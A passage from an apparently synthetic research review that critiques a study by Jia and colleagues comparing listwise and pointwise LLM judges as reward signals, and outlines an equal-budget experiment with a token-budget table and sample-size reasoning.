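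Both judges reduced the share of questions answered correctly but with contradictory reasoning, from 6.2% to 1.5% with the pointwise judge and 1.2% with the listwise one. The listwise judge's lead of 2.4 points in reliable accuracy therefore came almost entirely from getting more answers right. More than half of that lead came from the WeMath benchmark, where the listwise judge scored 70.8% and the pointwise judge 63.8%. The pointwise judge was slightly ahead on another benchmark, and the two were within half a point on a third.

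The listwise judge did better than the pointwise judge with fewer calls, but Jia and colleagues also gave it the reference answer, which the pointwise judge didn't see. That answer may have been especially useful because neither judge could see the image, so the result may be weaker evidence for listwise judging than it looks.

The reward rules also differed. With the pointwise judge, a wrong answer whose reasoning scored 0.9 earned 0.9, while a correct answer whose reasoning scored 0.2 earned 1.2. With the listwise judge, a wrong answer always earned 0 and a correct one at least 0.5. The listwise rule therefore gave the model a cleaner signal about correctness, even without any effect from the ranking. In a fairer comparison, the pointwise judge would see the reference answer and grade only the correct rollouts.

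When Jia and colleagues repeatedly judged answers to 500 prompts, the variance of a reward averaged 0.016 with listwise judging and 0.026 with pointwise judging. They interpret this as evidence that comparing answers makes the judge less sensitive to random variation.

However, the two variances aren't directly comparable, because the listwise method always gives wrong answers a ranking reward of 0, so their rewards have no variance. If half of the sampled answers were wrong and the average includes them, the variance among the ranked answers would be about 0.032, higher than the pointwise figure. The share of wrong answers isn't reported, so either method could have the lower variance.

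Even a fair comparison of variance would show only whether the judge gives consistent results on the same answers. Jia and colleagues don't mention shuffling the answers, and if the order is the same on every repeat, the variance won't reflect any constant position bias. They also didn't compare the judges' rankings of these answers with a trusted label.

### What an equal-budget comparison would need

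A fair comparison of listwise, pairwise and pointwise judging would use the same starting model, training prompts and judge for every format, and give the judge the same information. If the listwise judge sees a reference answer, the others should too. The judge would either be trained on the same labels for every format or only prompted. The experiment would also treat incorrect rollouts the same way and scale the rewards so that no format causes larger updates than another.

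The budget should be measured in tokens rather than calls. The limit in the table is 72,800 input tokens, the number needed to compare all pairs in a group of eight if each answer has 500 tokens and the instructions and prompt together have 300.

| Format | Tokens per call | Calls within the limit | Average judgments per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 800 | 88 | 11 |
| Pairs with four different pivots | 1,300 | 56 | 14 |
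| All pairs, both orders | 1,300 | 56 | 14 |
| Triplets | 1,800 | 40 | 15 |
| Whole group | 4,300 | 16 | 16 |

Under this limit, every format gets a similar number of judgments per rollout, so averaging no longer gives pairs and triplets an advantage. With sixteen whole-group calls, each rollout can appear twice in each of the eight positions, which evens out position bias. If the judge writes out its reasoning, the limit has to include those output tokens, which would reduce the number of pointwise calls most.

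A second test should use a small budget, because few developers would run 56 calls per group. Eight pointwise calls use 6,400 tokens in this example, more than one whole-group call but less than two. Comparing these options would show whether one listwise ranking is a good use of a small budget, which is a separate question from which format is best when budget is no concern. Both tests should include a conventional reward model, since it is faster than any judge that writes text and came close to the best results in two of the four studies.

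The experiment would need more training runs than any of these studies used. If scores vary between runs by about one point, as they did on Arena-Hard, each format needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Five runs per format can reliably detect only differences of nearly two points or more.

Researchers should also save groups of rollouts from the beginning, middle and end of training and have people rank some of them. Judging each group several times with the rollouts in different orders would measure how stable the judgments are, and comparing them with the human rankings would measure how well they agree with people. Some groups should contain eight nearly identical answers and others eight bad ones, because these are the hardest cases for a reward based on strict ranks.
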